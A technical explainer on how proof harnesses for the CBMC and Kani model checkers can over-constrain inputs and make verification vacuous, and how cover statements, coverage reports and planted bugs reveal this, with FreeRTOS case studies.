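# Proof harness assumptions and vacuous verification when model checkers grade code

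## How a harness decides what a model checker proves

Model checking proves facts about a program rather than testing it on sample inputs. A model checker takes source code and a property, such as that no statement writes outside its array, and searches a defined set of executions for one that breaks the property. If it finds one, it prints the inputs that lead to it. Otherwise it reports success, and engineers call the code verified. This result proves the property only for the executions in the set, and a small program called a harness determines most of what the set contains.

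Two widely used tools of this kind are CBMC, the C Bounded Model Checker, and Kani, which checks Rust programs by translating them into CBMC's internal format. A grader, meaning the people and tools that turn a verification result into a score, can run them on code from an AI model without reading the code or writing test cases. They can also catch failures on inputs that tests miss. The tutorial in Kani's *Getting started* has a function that crashes on only one of its roughly four billion possible inputs, 1023. A test with 10,000 random inputs passes, while Kani reports the crash immediately. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) link the rising demand for such automated checking to the growing use of AI to write software.

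### From a program to a formula

A deliberately small C function is enough to show each step of the method:

```c
uint8_t buf[16];

int put(uint8_t n) {
    if (n <= 16) {
        buf[n] = 1;
        return 0;
    }
    return -1;    /* error */
}
```

The array has 16 bytes, numbered 0 to 15, so the comparison should be `n < 16`. An 8-bit `n` can take 256 values. The function writes inside the array when `n` is 0 to 15, writes one byte past the end when `n` is 16, and returns the error code when `n` is 17 to 255.

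CBMC and Kani both use bounded model checking, which first removes loops. The tool "unrolls" each loop by copying its body a fixed number of times, leaving a finite program that can branch but not repeat. `put` has no loop, so this step doesn't change it. The tool then translates every statement into constraints on bits. In the CBMC documentation's example, `x = x+1`, 32 Boolean variables represent `x` before the assignment, another 32 represent it afterward, and the Boolean description of an adder circuit connects the two sets. In `put`, eight Boolean variables represent `n`, with 00010000 representing 16.

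Next comes the property. Nobody has to write one for `put`, because CBMC can insert a check at every array access, and at this write the check is n < 16. The tool joins the pieces into one formula:

E ∧ A ∧ ¬P

In the formula E ∧ A ∧ ¬P, E describes the executions of the unrolled program, A the assumptions in the harness and P the property; ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". (Kolyakov and colleagues include the assumptions in E and write E ∧ ¬P, but a separate A makes their effect easier to see.) A program called a solver then searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. Any solution represents an execution of the unrolled program that meets the assumptions and breaks the property, and the tool converts it into a readable trace. If there is no solution, no such execution exists, and CBMC prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL".

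For `put` the solver's work is easy to do by hand. The write happens only when n ≤ 16, and it breaks the property only when n ≥ 16. So E ∧ ¬P has solutions at n = 16 and nowhere else, and the whole formula shrinks to

A ∧ (n = 16)

The verdict on this function now depends on a single matter, which is whether A admits 16.

An empty P can also ruin the result. In *The C Bounded Model Checker*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) ran CBMC on an absolute-value function with none of the optional checks switched on. The tool generated zero conditions to check and printed its success message. With the overflow check on, the same function failed at −2147483648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. This mistake is fairly easy to catch, and easier than a mistake in A, because the output shows the count of zero one line above the verdict.

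### The parts of a harness

A harness creates inputs, restricts them, calls the code under verification and states what must hold. One for `put`, in C, looks like this:

```c
void harness(void) {
    uint8_t n = nondet_uint8();
    __CPROVER_assume(n < 16);
    int r = put(n);
    __CPROVER_assert((r == 0) == (n < 16), "accepts valid indexes only");
}
```

For a Rust translation of `put`, the Kani version has the same four steps:

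```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_put() {
    let n: u8 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(n < 16);
    let r = put(n);
    assert!((r == 0) == (n < 16));
}
```

The first line of each body produces a nondeterministic input, which the checker treats as any value of its type, so one run covers all 256 byte values. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compares such harnesses, which it calls unit proofs, with unit tests. Both check an isolated piece of code, but a unit test uses specific inputs and a unit proof covers every input the harness permits. The last line of each body adds a property written by the programmer to the automatic bounds check. This property can also fail only at n = 16, where the function returns 0 for an invalid index, so the arithmetic above still holds.

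The problem starts with the assume statement on the second line, which discards every execution in which its condition is false. Kroening and colleagues write that such a path "aborts without failure". If the same condition were in an assertion, an execution that violated it would make the run fail.

The position of an assumption also matters. The CProver manual's *Modeling with Assumptions* explains that assumptions affect only the checks that come after them, so a program that asserts x = 100 and assumes x = 100 on the next line still fails. An assumption in the middle of a function, or in a helper it calls, can therefore cut executions off halfway. The checks before that point are still genuine, but it's possible that no executions reach the later ones.

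The restriction can also be in a function contract, which both tools support. A `requires` clause beside the function states its precondition (what inputs must satisfy before the call), and an `ensures` clause states what must be true afterwards. Kani assumes the precondition before the call and asserts the `ensures` condition after it. A harness for a contract can then consist of a nondeterministic input and a call, without an assume statement, so a reviewer who reads only the harness will not see the restriction.

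### Why harnesses need assumptions

Without assumptions, the checker calls a function with inputs that the rest of the program never sends, and reports the resulting failures as if they were bugs. The Kani tutorial demonstrates this with a second version of the function that crashed on 1023. This version first asserts that the input is below 4096, because it isn't meant for larger numbers. A harness with an unrestricted input fails on that assertion. Adding `kani::assume(x < 4096)` makes the proof succeed.

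CBMC's *Proof harnesses* gives the example of a C function that copies the fifth character of a string buffer. With an unrestricted harness, CBMC reports failures because the pointer to the buffer may be null, the pointer inside the buffer may be null, or the text may be shorter than five characters. Two assumptions, that the buffer is well formed and that its length exceeds four, remove all of these failures. According to the documentation, programmers must then make sure that every call meets those conditions, and the proof does not hold for a call that breaks them.

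A harness can therefore restrict inputs without being wrong. If every caller of `put` first checks that n is below 16, then n < 16 is the right assumption and `put` always behaves correctly in that program. A harness is over-constrained when it excludes inputs or states that can occur in the real program. Whether it does depends on the callers, so it can't be determined from the formula or the function's text. From here on, we assume that the callers of `put` can send any byte.

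A second, less respectable reason for narrow harnesses is to save computing time. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, give a harness for Euclid's greatest-common-divisor algorithm that assumes only that both 64-bit inputs are positive. The loop can run 93 times, the formula is enormous, and the run did not finish within an hour. They solve this with a contract for the loop, which takes some skill to write, while shrinking the inputs takes none. Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOUP*, a system that writes harnesses automatically, list a conclusive result and a valid result as separate requirements because shallow limits and simple models can make a result conclusive at the expense of its validity.

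Most harnesses restrict which inputs a proof covers, often with a single line of code. Kolyakov and colleagues examined 2,005 harnesses and their configurations from 24 open-source C and Rust projects. They found explicit preconditions in 63% of the harnesses, with a median of one per harness.

### Four harnesses for one function

Changing only the assume statement in the harness for `put` gives four different proofs, or three proofs and a failure.

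| Assumption | Inputs admitted | What is left for the solver | Lines of `put` reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 256 | n = 16 | all | fails at n = 16 |
| n < 16 | 16 | n < 16 ∧ n = 16 | all except the error return | verified |
| n < 16 and n > 16 | 0 | n < 16 ∧ n > 16 ∧ n = 16 | none | verified |
| n ≠ 16 | 255 | n ≠ 16 ∧ n = 16 | all | verified |

With no assumption, the solver returns n = 16 and the tool reports the bad write. In the other rows, the solver determines only that the formula has no solution, though the reasons differ considerably.

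The contradictory assumption requires n to be both below and above 16, which is impossible, so A is false whatever n is. E ∧ A ∧ ¬P therefore has no solution for any program E and any property P. The tool would still report success if `put` were replaced with a function that writes to `buf[1000]`, or if someone added `assert(false)`, an assertion that fails whenever an execution reaches it. The CProver manual gives a smaller example, in which a program assumes x > 0, then assumes x < 0, then asserts that 0 equals 1, and the assertion passes. Vacuous verification is a successful proof in which no permitted execution reaches the property being checked. When a contradictory assumption comes before the call, this is true of every property at once, which is called full vacuity. Few people would write the two halves of a contradiction on adjacent lines. They are more likely to end up in different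 files, for example one in the harness and the other in a contract, where each looks reasonable alone. Delmas and colleagues warn that an assumption like `assume(false)` makes any proof vacuously true, and conclude that assumptions need to be reviewed as carefully as the code.

With the assumption n < 16, the checker still proves something about `put`. It checks the array write for 16 values of n, so it would find a different bug that occurred at n = 5. But no permitted execution reaches `return -1`. If the programmer had typed `return 0` there by mistake, the harness would not catch it, even though its own assertion forbids that. Verification can therefore be vacuous for one part of the code and meaningful for the rest. This kind of gap is at least detectable, because the coverage reports of both tools can show the unreached line.

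The harness excludes 240 inputs, but 239 of them never write to the array, so leaving them out doesn't affect the bounds check. Only the exclusion of the value 16 weakens it. The unreached error return hints that the assumption is too tight, but it points to the wrong line.

Assuming n ≠ 16 removes even that hint. The harness admits 255 of 256 inputs, both branches run, and every line of `put` is reached. An `assert(false)` placed at the end of the harness fails, as it should, which rules out full vacuity. But the proof doesn't cover 16, the one input that matters. Reachability tests, whether cover statements (requests that the checker find an execution reaching a given line) or coverage reports, can't be relied on to reveal this kind of over-constraint, because the assumption excludes a value while leaving every line reachable. Someone has to read the assumption and ask whether a caller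 can send 16, or else try the harness on a bug whose location is already known. Kolyakov and colleagues point to an older literature on detecting vacuity as a basis for automatic checks, but whether 16 can occur still depends on the callers.

An assumption like n ≠ 16 can result from a slip in an ordinary procedure. In Amusuo and colleagues' method for writing unit proofs, an engineer starts with loose models of whatever surrounds the function, runs the checker, and goes through the violations it reports. Each violation is either a real bug, which the engineer fixes, or a product of the loose model, which the engineer tightens until the violation goes away. Suppose the checker reports a violation in `put` at n = 16, and the engineer decides that no caller would send that value and excludes it. This improves the harness if the engineer is right, but if a caller can send 16, it hides the bug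 while changing as little else as possible, including coverage.

Here the model checker misses the bug whether the harness admits 255 inputs or none, so the share of inputs that a harness admits is a poor guide to its worth.

### Stubs and loop limits

A harness can also exclude executions without an assume statement. Verifying a function together with everything it calls often takes too much computation, so engineers replace some of the called functions with simplified versions called stubs. Kolyakov and colleagues found stubs in 31.2% of the harnesses they studied. Suppose `put` took its n from a function `read_length()`, and the harness replaced that function with a stub that returns any value below 16. The stub would restrict the proof to n < 16, just as an assume statement would, but the harness itself would look unrestricted.

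The CBMC documentation gives an example in which a function receives a number from the network and asserts that it is positive. The assertion fails when the stub for the network call can return any integer. The proof succeeds once the stub is restricted to positive integers, on the supposition that this network carries no others, so the result applies to the real program only if that supposition is true.

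A single value can decide the result in a stub, as it does in `put`. In the example that Amusuo and colleagues use to explain AutoSOUP, a loop writes records into an array and runs one step too far, and the number of records comes from a function outside the verified code. A stub that returns only values below 10 hides the error, while one that can also return 10 exposes it. Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, describe a less obvious case in which a helper function can return one particular negative number, but only when its input is the smallest 16-bit integer. If the stub omits that value, the checker may miss a real assertion failure. They say a harness must admit every input, state and helper behaviour that can occur in the real system, and must also be precise enough for the checker to reach a verdict. These requirements conflict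 because the easy way to meet the first is to admit everything, which brings back the false alarms.

When CBMC finds a call to a function with no body, it prints a warning and assumes that the function returns an arbitrary value and has no side effects. CBMC's *Proof assumptions* calls this a serious assumption, because almost every C function changes something. The arbitrary value may be one the real function never returns, which can cause false alarms, and ignoring side effects can hide bugs in the same run. Kani does not check a plain stub against the function it replaces. It is safer to replace the function with a contract that Kani has already checked against the code. Kani then also asserts the precondition at each call and reports a failure if the caller breaks it.

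A loop limit excludes executions that need more passes through a loop than the limit allows. For example, a variant of `put` might clear the array with a loop counting from 0 to 16, whose seventeenth pass writes outside the array. If the tool unrolls the body 16 times and ignores longer executions, it does not check that pass. Both tools can detect this with an unwinding assertion, which is placed after the last copy of the loop body and fails if any permitted execution needs another pass. CBMC's *What is loop unwinding?* tells users to always enable it, and Kolyakov and colleagues found it in use in all 24 of their projects. A loop limit that is too low is therefore the only exclusion the tools report automatically, provided the option is on.

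An engineer can satisfy the unwinding assertion by raising the limit or by shrinking the input until the loop ends sooner, but a smaller input is another assumption. The Kani tutorial fixes its array at 10 entries so that its loop stays within bounds, then acknowledges that the proof covers arrays of that size and that a new bug could appear at 11. The CBMC documentation gives the example of a harness that models network packets of at most 1,024 bytes. It notes that the proof covers only packets up to that size, though it is tempting to call the function memory safe without that qualification.

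### The same verdict as a grade

An engineer who has just written a harness usually remembers what it leaves out, but the grade reaches people who have never seen the harness. If the grade records only "verified", they can't tell from it whether the proof covered 16 inputs, 255 or none.

When `put` is corrected to read `n < 16`, it passes under all four harnesses, but the faulty version also passes under three of them. Only the harness with no assumption distinguishes the two versions, as a grader must. The other three differ in how much they miss, although a score based only on the verdict does not show this. The contradictory harness passes any program. The harness that assumes n < 16 would still catch a bad write at any valid index. The one that assumes n ≠ 16 would catch everything except the bug at 16, including a wrong return value on the error path.

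A grader is more likely to hear about a harness that is too loose than one that is too tight. When a harness is too loose, the checker reports a failure with a concrete input. The programmer can object that no caller sends that input, and someone can investigate. A harness that is too tight produces no trace or input, and the person whose faulty code passed has little reason to complain. According to the CBMC documentation, communicating a proof's assumptions clearly to the people who rely on it may be the hardest part of the work. For a grade, that means at least publishing the harness, its stubs and its loop limits with the score.

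## Cover statements and coverage reports in Kani and CBMC

Many over-constrained harnesses make part of the code unreachable, and a model checker can detect this automatically. It already has a formula for the permitted executions, so it can search for one that reaches a given line, just as it searches for one that violates a property. Programmers can write these reachability checks individually as cover statements, or have the tool insert one for each part of the code and print a coverage report.

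### An assertion turned around

`kani::cover!(condition)` makes Kani search for a permitted execution that reaches that line with the condition true. Kani's developers added it in version 0.18 and explained it by asking whether a 16-bit integer above 8 can have a cube of 8 if the multiplication keeps only the lowest 16 bits. The harness creates a nondeterministic `x`, computes its cube and, where x > 8, covers the condition that the cube equals 8. The solver finds 16386, 32770 or 49154. When the developers replaced both 8s with 27, Kani proved that no such integer exists.

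An assertion fails when the formula E ∧ A ∧ ¬P has a solution. For a cover statement, the solver checks E ∧ A ∧ C, where C means that the execution reaches this line and the condition is true there. Kani reuses its assertion check for this by asserting the negation of the condition. An execution that fails this assertion satisfies the cover statement.

This reversal makes covers useful for detecting vacuity. Contradictory assumptions leave both formulas without a solution, so every later assertion passes and every later cover fails.

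### What the result codes mean

According to Kani's proposal document, *Cover statement*, the tool inserts two hidden assertions because one can't distinguish a line that no execution reaches from a line where the condition is never true. The first is `assert(false)`, which fails if any execution reaches it, and the second asserts the negated condition. Together they give three results, and Kani's *Verification results* has an example of each.

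A cover is SATISFIED if both hidden assertions fail, which means Kani found an execution that meets the cover's condition. In the example, a loop subtracts the smaller of two 8-bit numbers from the larger on each pass, and the cover checks whether the numbers can be 24 and 72 after at least three passes. Kani finds starting values that produce this result.

Kani reports a cover statement as UNSATISFIABLE if executions reach it but its condition is never true. For example, a harness might take any five bytes that form valid UTF-8 text and cover the case where they contain at most one character. This case is impossible because a UTF-8 character takes up at most four bytes.

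UNREACHABLE means that no execution reaches the cover statement. The example here has two non-empty ranges of integers and two nested conditions. The outer condition requires the second range to start after the first ends, and the inner one requires the second range to end before the first ends. The conditions can't both be true, so no execution reaches a cover statement inside the inner one.

A fourth result, UNDETERMINED, replaces the last two when a loop limit is too low or the code reaches a language feature that Kani doesn't support. The missing execution might then be in the part Kani did not explore.

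Kani also reports assertions as UNREACHABLE, which is usually much less alarming. In the documentation's example, x is 5, y is x + 2, and an assertion sits inside `if x > y`. The assertion holds vacuously, and Kani counts it among the checks that did not fail. Such results are common because Kani inserts checks throughout the code, including library code, and one harness exercises only part of it. In the documentation's sample summary, 41 of 786 checks are unreachable. A programmer writes a cover, however, expecting some execution to satisfy it, so Kani's documentation treats an unreachable or unsatisfiable cover as a possible sign of an incomplete proof.

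The absence of UNREACHABLE in a Kani report is weak evidence that the checked code is reachable, because Kani tests reachability only for assertion macros, arithmetic and negation overflow, array indexes and division by zero. Other checks, such as those on null pointers, can show SUCCESS on a line that no execution reaches.

### Why a failed cover leaves the verdict alone

The same sample summary shows 0 of 1 cover properties satisfied, followed by "VERIFICATION:- SUCCESSFUL". Kani deliberately doesn't treat an unsatisfied cover as a verification failure. The proposal gives the example of a project with two harnesses, only one of which calls a function `foo` that contains a cover statement. The cover is unreachable from the other harness, and if that counted as a failure, the harness would fail because of code it was never meant to check.

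The proposal also describes an option, `--fail-uncoverable`, that makes any unsatisfied cover fail the run. Certora's verifier for programs on the Solana blockchain is this strict by default. According to its guide, *Understanding Prover Output for Solana Programs*, the equivalent statement has only two results, and an unreachable condition counts as FAILED.

By default, Kani can report a successful verification even when covers fail. This is reasonable for a programmer who reads the whole report, but it can mislead a grader that reads only the last line. Someone could put a cover after every statement of the contradictory harness for `put`, see all of them fail, and still get the same verdict as for a sound proof. The grader therefore has to read the cover results too, and know which covers matter. A summary with 30 of 35 satisfied may be fine if the other five are in functions that this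 harness doesn't call. A simple solution is to put the covers in the harness itself and require all of them to succeed.

### The assert(false) test and where to place checks

A simpler test works in any model checker that supports assertions. The programmer adds `assert(false)` at some point in the harness and runs the tool, expecting a failure. If verification still succeeds, no permitted execution reaches that point, so any assertion placed there would pass.

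The drawback is that a healthy harness now fails, so the programmer has to remove the line before the real run. Kani's developers gave this as a reason for adding covers, which can stay in the harness permanently. In Rust, a failing `assert!` also ends the execution, so the first test would make a second one further down unreachable, whereas covers don't interfere with one another.

Kani's `should_panic` attribute can turn the test into an overall verdict. It makes a harness fail if no execution panics (Rust's term for stopping on an error). A grader could keep a second copy of each harness, marked with this attribute and ending in `assert!(false)`. If the assumptions contradict each other, that copy fails. But Kani can't require the panic to occur at a particular line, so a panic inside the function would also satisfy the attribute, even if no execution reached the end of the harness.

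Position matters for covers and `assert(false)` alike, because each tests only the point where it stands. A harness for `put` might have these three:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_put() {
    let n: u8 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(n < 16);
    kani::cover!();            // some input meets the assumption
    let r = put(n);
    kani::cover!(r == 0);      // some call succeeds
    kani::cover!(r == -1);     // some call returns the error
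    assert!((r == 0) == (n < 16));
}
```

The first cover has no condition, so Kani treats it as always true. It comes right after the assumption and detects a contradiction among the harness's own assume statements. It can't detect a later contradiction, for example in a stub that `put` calls. If the stub's assumptions rule out every return value, executions stop inside the call, and only a check after the call can reveal this.

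The other two covers come after the call and also test the branches of `put`. Programmers usually put such a check in the branch itself, but a grader may prefer not to edit the code it is grading, and here the return value identifies the branch. With the assumption n < 16, the last cover is UNSATISFIABLE because executions reach it but r is never −1. A cover placed beside `return -1` would instead be UNREACHABLE.

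A check beside each assertion is useful when the assertion runs only under some condition. In one of Kani's examples, a rectangle's `stretch` method multiplies both sides by a factor and returns nothing if the result is too large for a 64-bit integer. The harness compares the new rectangle with the old one only if `stretch` returns a rectangle. If the harness's assumptions allowed only sizes and factors that cause overflow, the comparison would never run.

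An assertion can also contain its condition, as in "if the index is invalid, the function returns an error". If the index is valid every time execution reaches that line, the assertion passes without testing the error. Covering the line alone doesn't detect this, so the cover statement has to require an invalid index.

### From a satisfied cover to a unit test

When a cover is satisfied, the solver has found a value for every nondeterministic input, and Kani can write those values into an ordinary Rust unit test, a feature called concrete playback. Kani's *Internship Projects 2022* (2022) outlines how it works. Kani reads CBMC's trace, extracts the value that each call to `kani::any()` received, and stores it as a list of bytes. The generated test runs the same harness with a substitute for `kani::any()` that returns the stored bytes. For the cube puzzle, 16386 is stored as the bytes 2 and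 64, low byte first, because 2 + 64 × 256 = 16386.

The developers first built the feature to debug failed assertions, and Kani now generates tests for satisfied covers too. For the cover on `put`'s error return, a reviewer would get a test with a specific n, such as 200, and could step through it in a debugger and check whether any caller passes that value.

The test shows one input that satisfies the cover, but not how many others do. If the harness assumed that n is either below 16 or exactly 200, the cover on the error return would be satisfied and the test would use 200. The test might also use 200 if the harness allowed every byte value.

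The programmer must run a concrete playback test with the version of Kani that generated it, and concrete playback doesn't work with Kani's stubs. The second limit is unfortunate because a concrete input would help a reviewer notice a restriction hidden in a stub.

### How a model checker measures coverage

A coverage report applies the same reachability test throughout the program. CBMC produces the report in a separate run with the option `--cover location`. As CBMC's *Coverage checking* explains, the tool divides the program into basic blocks, stretches of straight-line code that end in a jump. For each block, the solver determines whether any input could reach it along any path. A companion tool, CBMC viewer, colours the reached lines green and the others red.

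According to the documentation, unexpectedly low coverage is usually a sign that the harness models too little of the program's state or constrains it too much. The coverage run can take longer than the proof run because a program may have many more blocks than properties. Users also have to leave out unwinding assertions during the coverage run, so they need the proof run to check whether the loop limits are high enough.

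Kani's developers have tried two designs for coverage reports. Kani's *Line coverage* describes the first, which put a hidden `assert(false)` before every statement. Kani marked a line FULL if executions reached all the checks on it, NONE if they reached none, and PARTIAL otherwise. The developers later cancelled this design, partly because users found the output hard to interpret. Kani's *Source-based code coverage* describes the replacement, which places one check in each region of code that the Rust compiler already marks for measuring test coverage.

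A coverage region can be smaller than a line. In *RFC*, a change request, Kani developer adpaco-aws (2024) gives the example of a function that begins with `if val < 3 || val == 42`. The harness calls it with 1 and then with 2. Although the line runs twice, Kani reports the second comparison as uncovered, because both values are below 3 and Rust never evaluates the rest. In the request's timings for 14 benchmarks, coverage made almost no difference to runs of up to a minute, but the worst-affected longer runs took two to three times as long as verification alone.

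Kani's *Coverage* shows how an over-constrained harness appears in a coverage report, using the tutorial function that accepts numbers below 4096. With the assumption x < 4096, the report marks every line of the function as FULL, but with x < 2048 it marks line 24, which handles the larger numbers, as NONE.

These reports look like test coverage reports, but they measure what could happen under the harness, which the solver works out without running the program. For test coverage, a compiler adds counters to the program, and the report shows which ones went up when the tests ran. The two methods give almost the same result in the example with 1 and 2 only because that harness has no nondeterministic inputs.

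Both "covered" and "uncovered" mean more when inputs are nondeterministic. A test suite counts a line as covered if a single test ran it, and other inputs may still make it fail. After a successful proof, the checker has examined every permitted execution through a covered line for the properties it was given. For `put`, two tests with n = 3 and n = 200 reach every statement, and so does the harness that assumes n ≠ 16. The tests check two inputs and the harness checks 255, but both would show 100% coverage and both miss the bug.

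An uncovered line in a verification report means that no permitted input can reach it, provided the loop limits are high enough, whereas in a test report it may only mean that nobody has written the right test. When a line is unreachable, usually either the code is dead or the harness excludes the inputs that would reach it. Kani's developers illustrate dead code with a function that builds a network address from an 8-bit host number. Their harness allows every host number, so if a branch is unreachable, they can conclude that it is dead and remove it. If the harness contained an assume statement, they would first have to check whether it excluded the inputs that reach the branch.

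Tomb (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, defines coverage more strictly, counting code as uncovered if someone could change it without making the proof fail. The paper applies this definition to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A reachable line can still be uncovered under this definition, for instance if no property depends on its result.

### The four harnesses for `put` again

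The table shows the faulty version of `put`, which has four statements, with the three covers from the harness above. The last column adds a fourth cover, placed right after the assumption, that checks whether n can be 16.

| Assumption | Verdict | Cover after the assumption | Cover r = 0 | Cover r = −1 | Statements reached | Cover n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | fails | SATISFIED | SATISFIED | SATISFIED | 4 of 4 | SATISFIED |
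| n < 16 | verified | SATISFIED | SATISFIED | UNSATISFIABLE | 3 of 4 | UNSATISFIABLE |
| n < 16 and n > 16 | verified | UNREACHABLE | UNREACHABLE | UNREACHABLE | 0 of 4 | UNREACHABLE |
| n ≠ 16 | verified | SATISFIED | SATISFIED | SATISFIED | 4 of 4 | UNSATISFIABLE |

Any of the checks exposes the contradictory harness, as would an `assert(false)` after the assumption. One extra line in each harness is therefore enough to detect full vacuity, and a grader has little reason to omit it.

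The harness that assumes n < 16 passes the `assert(false)` test because 16 inputs satisfy the assumption. A coverage report and a cover statement on the error return both show that the harness never reaches that return. With the coverage report, nobody has to think of the error return beforehand, but someone has to decide whether the uncovered statement matters.

With n ≠ 16, the first three covers and the coverage report give the same results as with no assumption, because E ∧ A ∧ C has a solution as long as one permitted input satisfies C. A cover therefore detects an exclusion only if the harness excludes every input that would satisfy it. A coverage report is a collection of covers without conditions, and the excluded value 16 takes the same path through `put` as 0 to 15. The harness could exclude 15 of those 17 values and the report would still show 100%.

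Only the cover for n = 16 makes a difference, and somebody has to think of checking 16. Kani's developers give a realistic example in which they want to verify a function that generates arrays where the last element of every slice, or contiguous part, is at least the sum of the elements before it. Their harness picks an arbitrary slice of a five-element array by choosing a start and an end, and it assumes that the end is less than the array's length. A Rust range written `start..end` excludes `end`, so no slice ever includes the array's last element, even though the assumption looks like a sensible bounds check.

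Verification succeeds, and a cover statement for an empty slice is satisfied, but a second one, for a slice as long as the array, is UNSATISFIABLE. To confirm that this matters, the developers replace the function's output with the array [5, 8, 20, 57, 70], which breaks the rule because 20 + 57 is more than 70, and verification still succeeds. Line coverage would not have revealed the problem, since slices of up to four elements already exercise every line of the code that checks the rule.

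The developers' first repair switches to a range that includes its end. This satisfies the full-length cover but makes the empty-slice cover UNSATISFIABLE, so the harness now excludes empty slices instead of full-length ones. They then return to the original range and allow the end to equal the array's length. Both covers are satisfied, and the bad array fails. They also suggest adding a cover for every slice length from 0 to 5.

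Both errors were at the edge of a range, which is a good place to look for them. A grader could automatically write cover statements for such edge values from the comparisons in the code. For `n <= 16`, it would generate covers for 15, 16 and 17. The harness that excludes 16 would fail the cover for 16, so its reviewer would know which value to ask about.

This works less well when the code tests a computed value. Suppose a function compares the wrapped cube of x with 8, as in the puzzle, and has a bug that appears only when x is 16386. The input x = 2 satisfies a cover for a cube of 8, so the cover would succeed even if the harness excluded 16386, and someone reading the comparison would have no reason to try that number.

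## Faulty assumptions in harnesses written by experts

Programmers who know model checkers well also write over-constrained harnesses, and some of these have stayed in use for years. Researchers have found examples in FreeRTOS (an operating system for small devices), a C library from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and a Rust library for x86-64 processors. Reading a coverage report is enough to reveal some of these errors, but researchers found others only by putting a known bug back into the code or removing an assumption.

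### An invalid packet length in FreeRTOS

FreeRTOS's network code parses data from outside the device, so attackers may be able to exploit memory errors in it. FreeRTOS engineers have written CBMC harnesses for this code. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* compares eight of these harnesses, all from 2020, with new ones that Amusuo and colleagues wrote for the same functions.

The new harnesses reached more of the code than the old ones, and the largest differences in coverage came from mistakes in the old harnesses. FreeRTOS's harness for `ProcessReceivedTCPPacket`, which handles incoming TCP packets, reached only 10.76% of the lines because an assumption fixed the packet length at an invalid value.

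Amusuo and colleagues don't give the value, but the function's source code shows how a single wrong number can have this effect. In Amazon's *FreeRTOS_TCP_IP_IPv4.c* (2022), the function reads a few header fields and then compares the packet's length with the combined size of the Ethernet, IP and TCP headers, normally 14 + 20 + 20 = 54 bytes. If the packet is shorter, the function records a failure and returns without running most of its code, which finds the packet's connection, handles that connection's state and parses TCP options.

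If a harness fixed the length at 40 bytes, those bytes could still hold any values, so the proof would cover 2³²⁰ different packets. The function would reject all of them at the length check.

The FreeRTOS harness for `DNS_ParseDNSReply`, a function that reads replies from name servers, reached only 5.75% of the lines, which Amusuo and colleagues attribute to a similar problem. That harness also fixed the size of its packet buffer, although the project's harness for ICMP packets, the kind that `ping` sends, took the safer approach of allowing any length up to a limit.

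A second harness for the same function helps rule out dead code as the cause of low coverage. If it reaches lines that the first one can't, either the first harness excludes inputs that lead there, or the second admits inputs that never occur. For the TCP function, the first explanation is the right one, since packets of valid length are ordinary traffic. Amusuo and colleagues add that FreeRTOS's engineers could have caught this error without a second harness if they had used coverage to judge whether the proof was complete.

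The older harnesses were better in one respect. They included every source file that the function could reach, while the new ones added a file only when a reported failure required it. Leaving out the other files made the new harnesses faster, but it initially hid three bugs across the whole study.

### Known bugs put back into FreeRTOS

A more direct way to judge a harness is to run it on a planted defect, a known bug deliberately put into the code. In *A Unit Proofing Framework for Software Implementation Verification*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2024) reintroduced 11 publicly reported memory-safety vulnerabilities into FreeRTOS by removing the input checks that had fixed them. The project's own harnesses exposed five of the vulnerabilities. After the researchers repaired the harnesses, the harnesses exposed all 11.

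Three of the six misses came from assumptions about inputs. One of the missed vulnerabilities occurs only when a packet ends partway through its header, but the harness assumed that every packet contained the whole header. This resembles the assumption n ≠ 16 for `put`. Packets with complete headers can still reach the code that reads the header, so a coverage report might not reveal the problem.

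A stub hid a fourth bug. The verified function computed a pointer to memory outside its array, but the pointer was used only in a function it called, and the stub for that function didn't check whether the pointer was valid. In another case the harness ran with CBMC's division-by-zero check switched off, so it missed a division by zero.

The remaining harness was out of date. Developers had changed the function's signature, meaning its name, parameters or return type, without updating the harness, which then called a function that no longer existed. CBMC accepted the call with a warning and verified nothing in the real function. Coverage didn't reveal the mistake, because the tool counted only lines the harness could reach, which no longer included the function. When the researchers repaired the harness, they found a new high-severity vulnerability. CBMC's developers responded by making calls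 to undefined functions an error by default.

Eleven vulnerabilities in one project are too few to estimate how often expert harnesses miss bugs. But ten of them have identifiers from 2018, so engineers writing harnesses in 2020 could have run the same test.

### Deriving assumptions from failed runs

The 2025 study also tested the method described earlier, in which an engineer starts with loose models and tightens them in response to the checker's reports. Amusuo and colleagues do this in a fixed order. The first version of a harness calls the function with nondeterministic inputs and limits every loop to one pass. If the run doesn't finish, the engineer simplifies, for instance by replacing a complicated function with a stub.

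The engineer next checks coverage by looking for lines that no execution reaches, then raises loop limits or enlarges buffers until the harness reaches them. The engineer would catch a harness with an invalid packet length at this step.

The engineer deals with the failures CBMC reports only after that. If a failure comes from an unknown input, the engineer adds the smallest precondition that removes it, then checks whether any caller can break that precondition. If one can, the failure is a real bug. The harness is complete when the run terminates, every reachable line has been covered, and the engineer has resolved each reported failure.

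Choosing the smallest precondition excludes as few good inputs as possible, but it can produce an assumption that is hard to notice, such as n ≠ 16. The method therefore depends on examining callers, which was its least systematic step. The researchers had no tool for this and used experience and intuition to decide which preconditions looked doubtful enough to investigate.

They tested the method on 73 functions, each with its helper functions, from FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT, which are operating systems for small devices. These functions had contained 89 known memory-safety bugs. One researcher selected the functions and reintroduced the bugs, while others wrote the harnesses without knowing what the bugs were.

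As written, the harnesses exposed 66 of the 89 bugs, or 74%. They exposed another eight after the researchers widened them. Four of these bugs needed higher loop limits, one needed longer strings, and three needed another source file.

Most of the bugs that needed higher loop limits involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. The researchers had raised a loop limit only if that reached new lines of code. A copying loop can reach all its lines on the first pass, long before it writes past the end of the buffer, so the researchers saw full coverage and stopped raising the limit too early.

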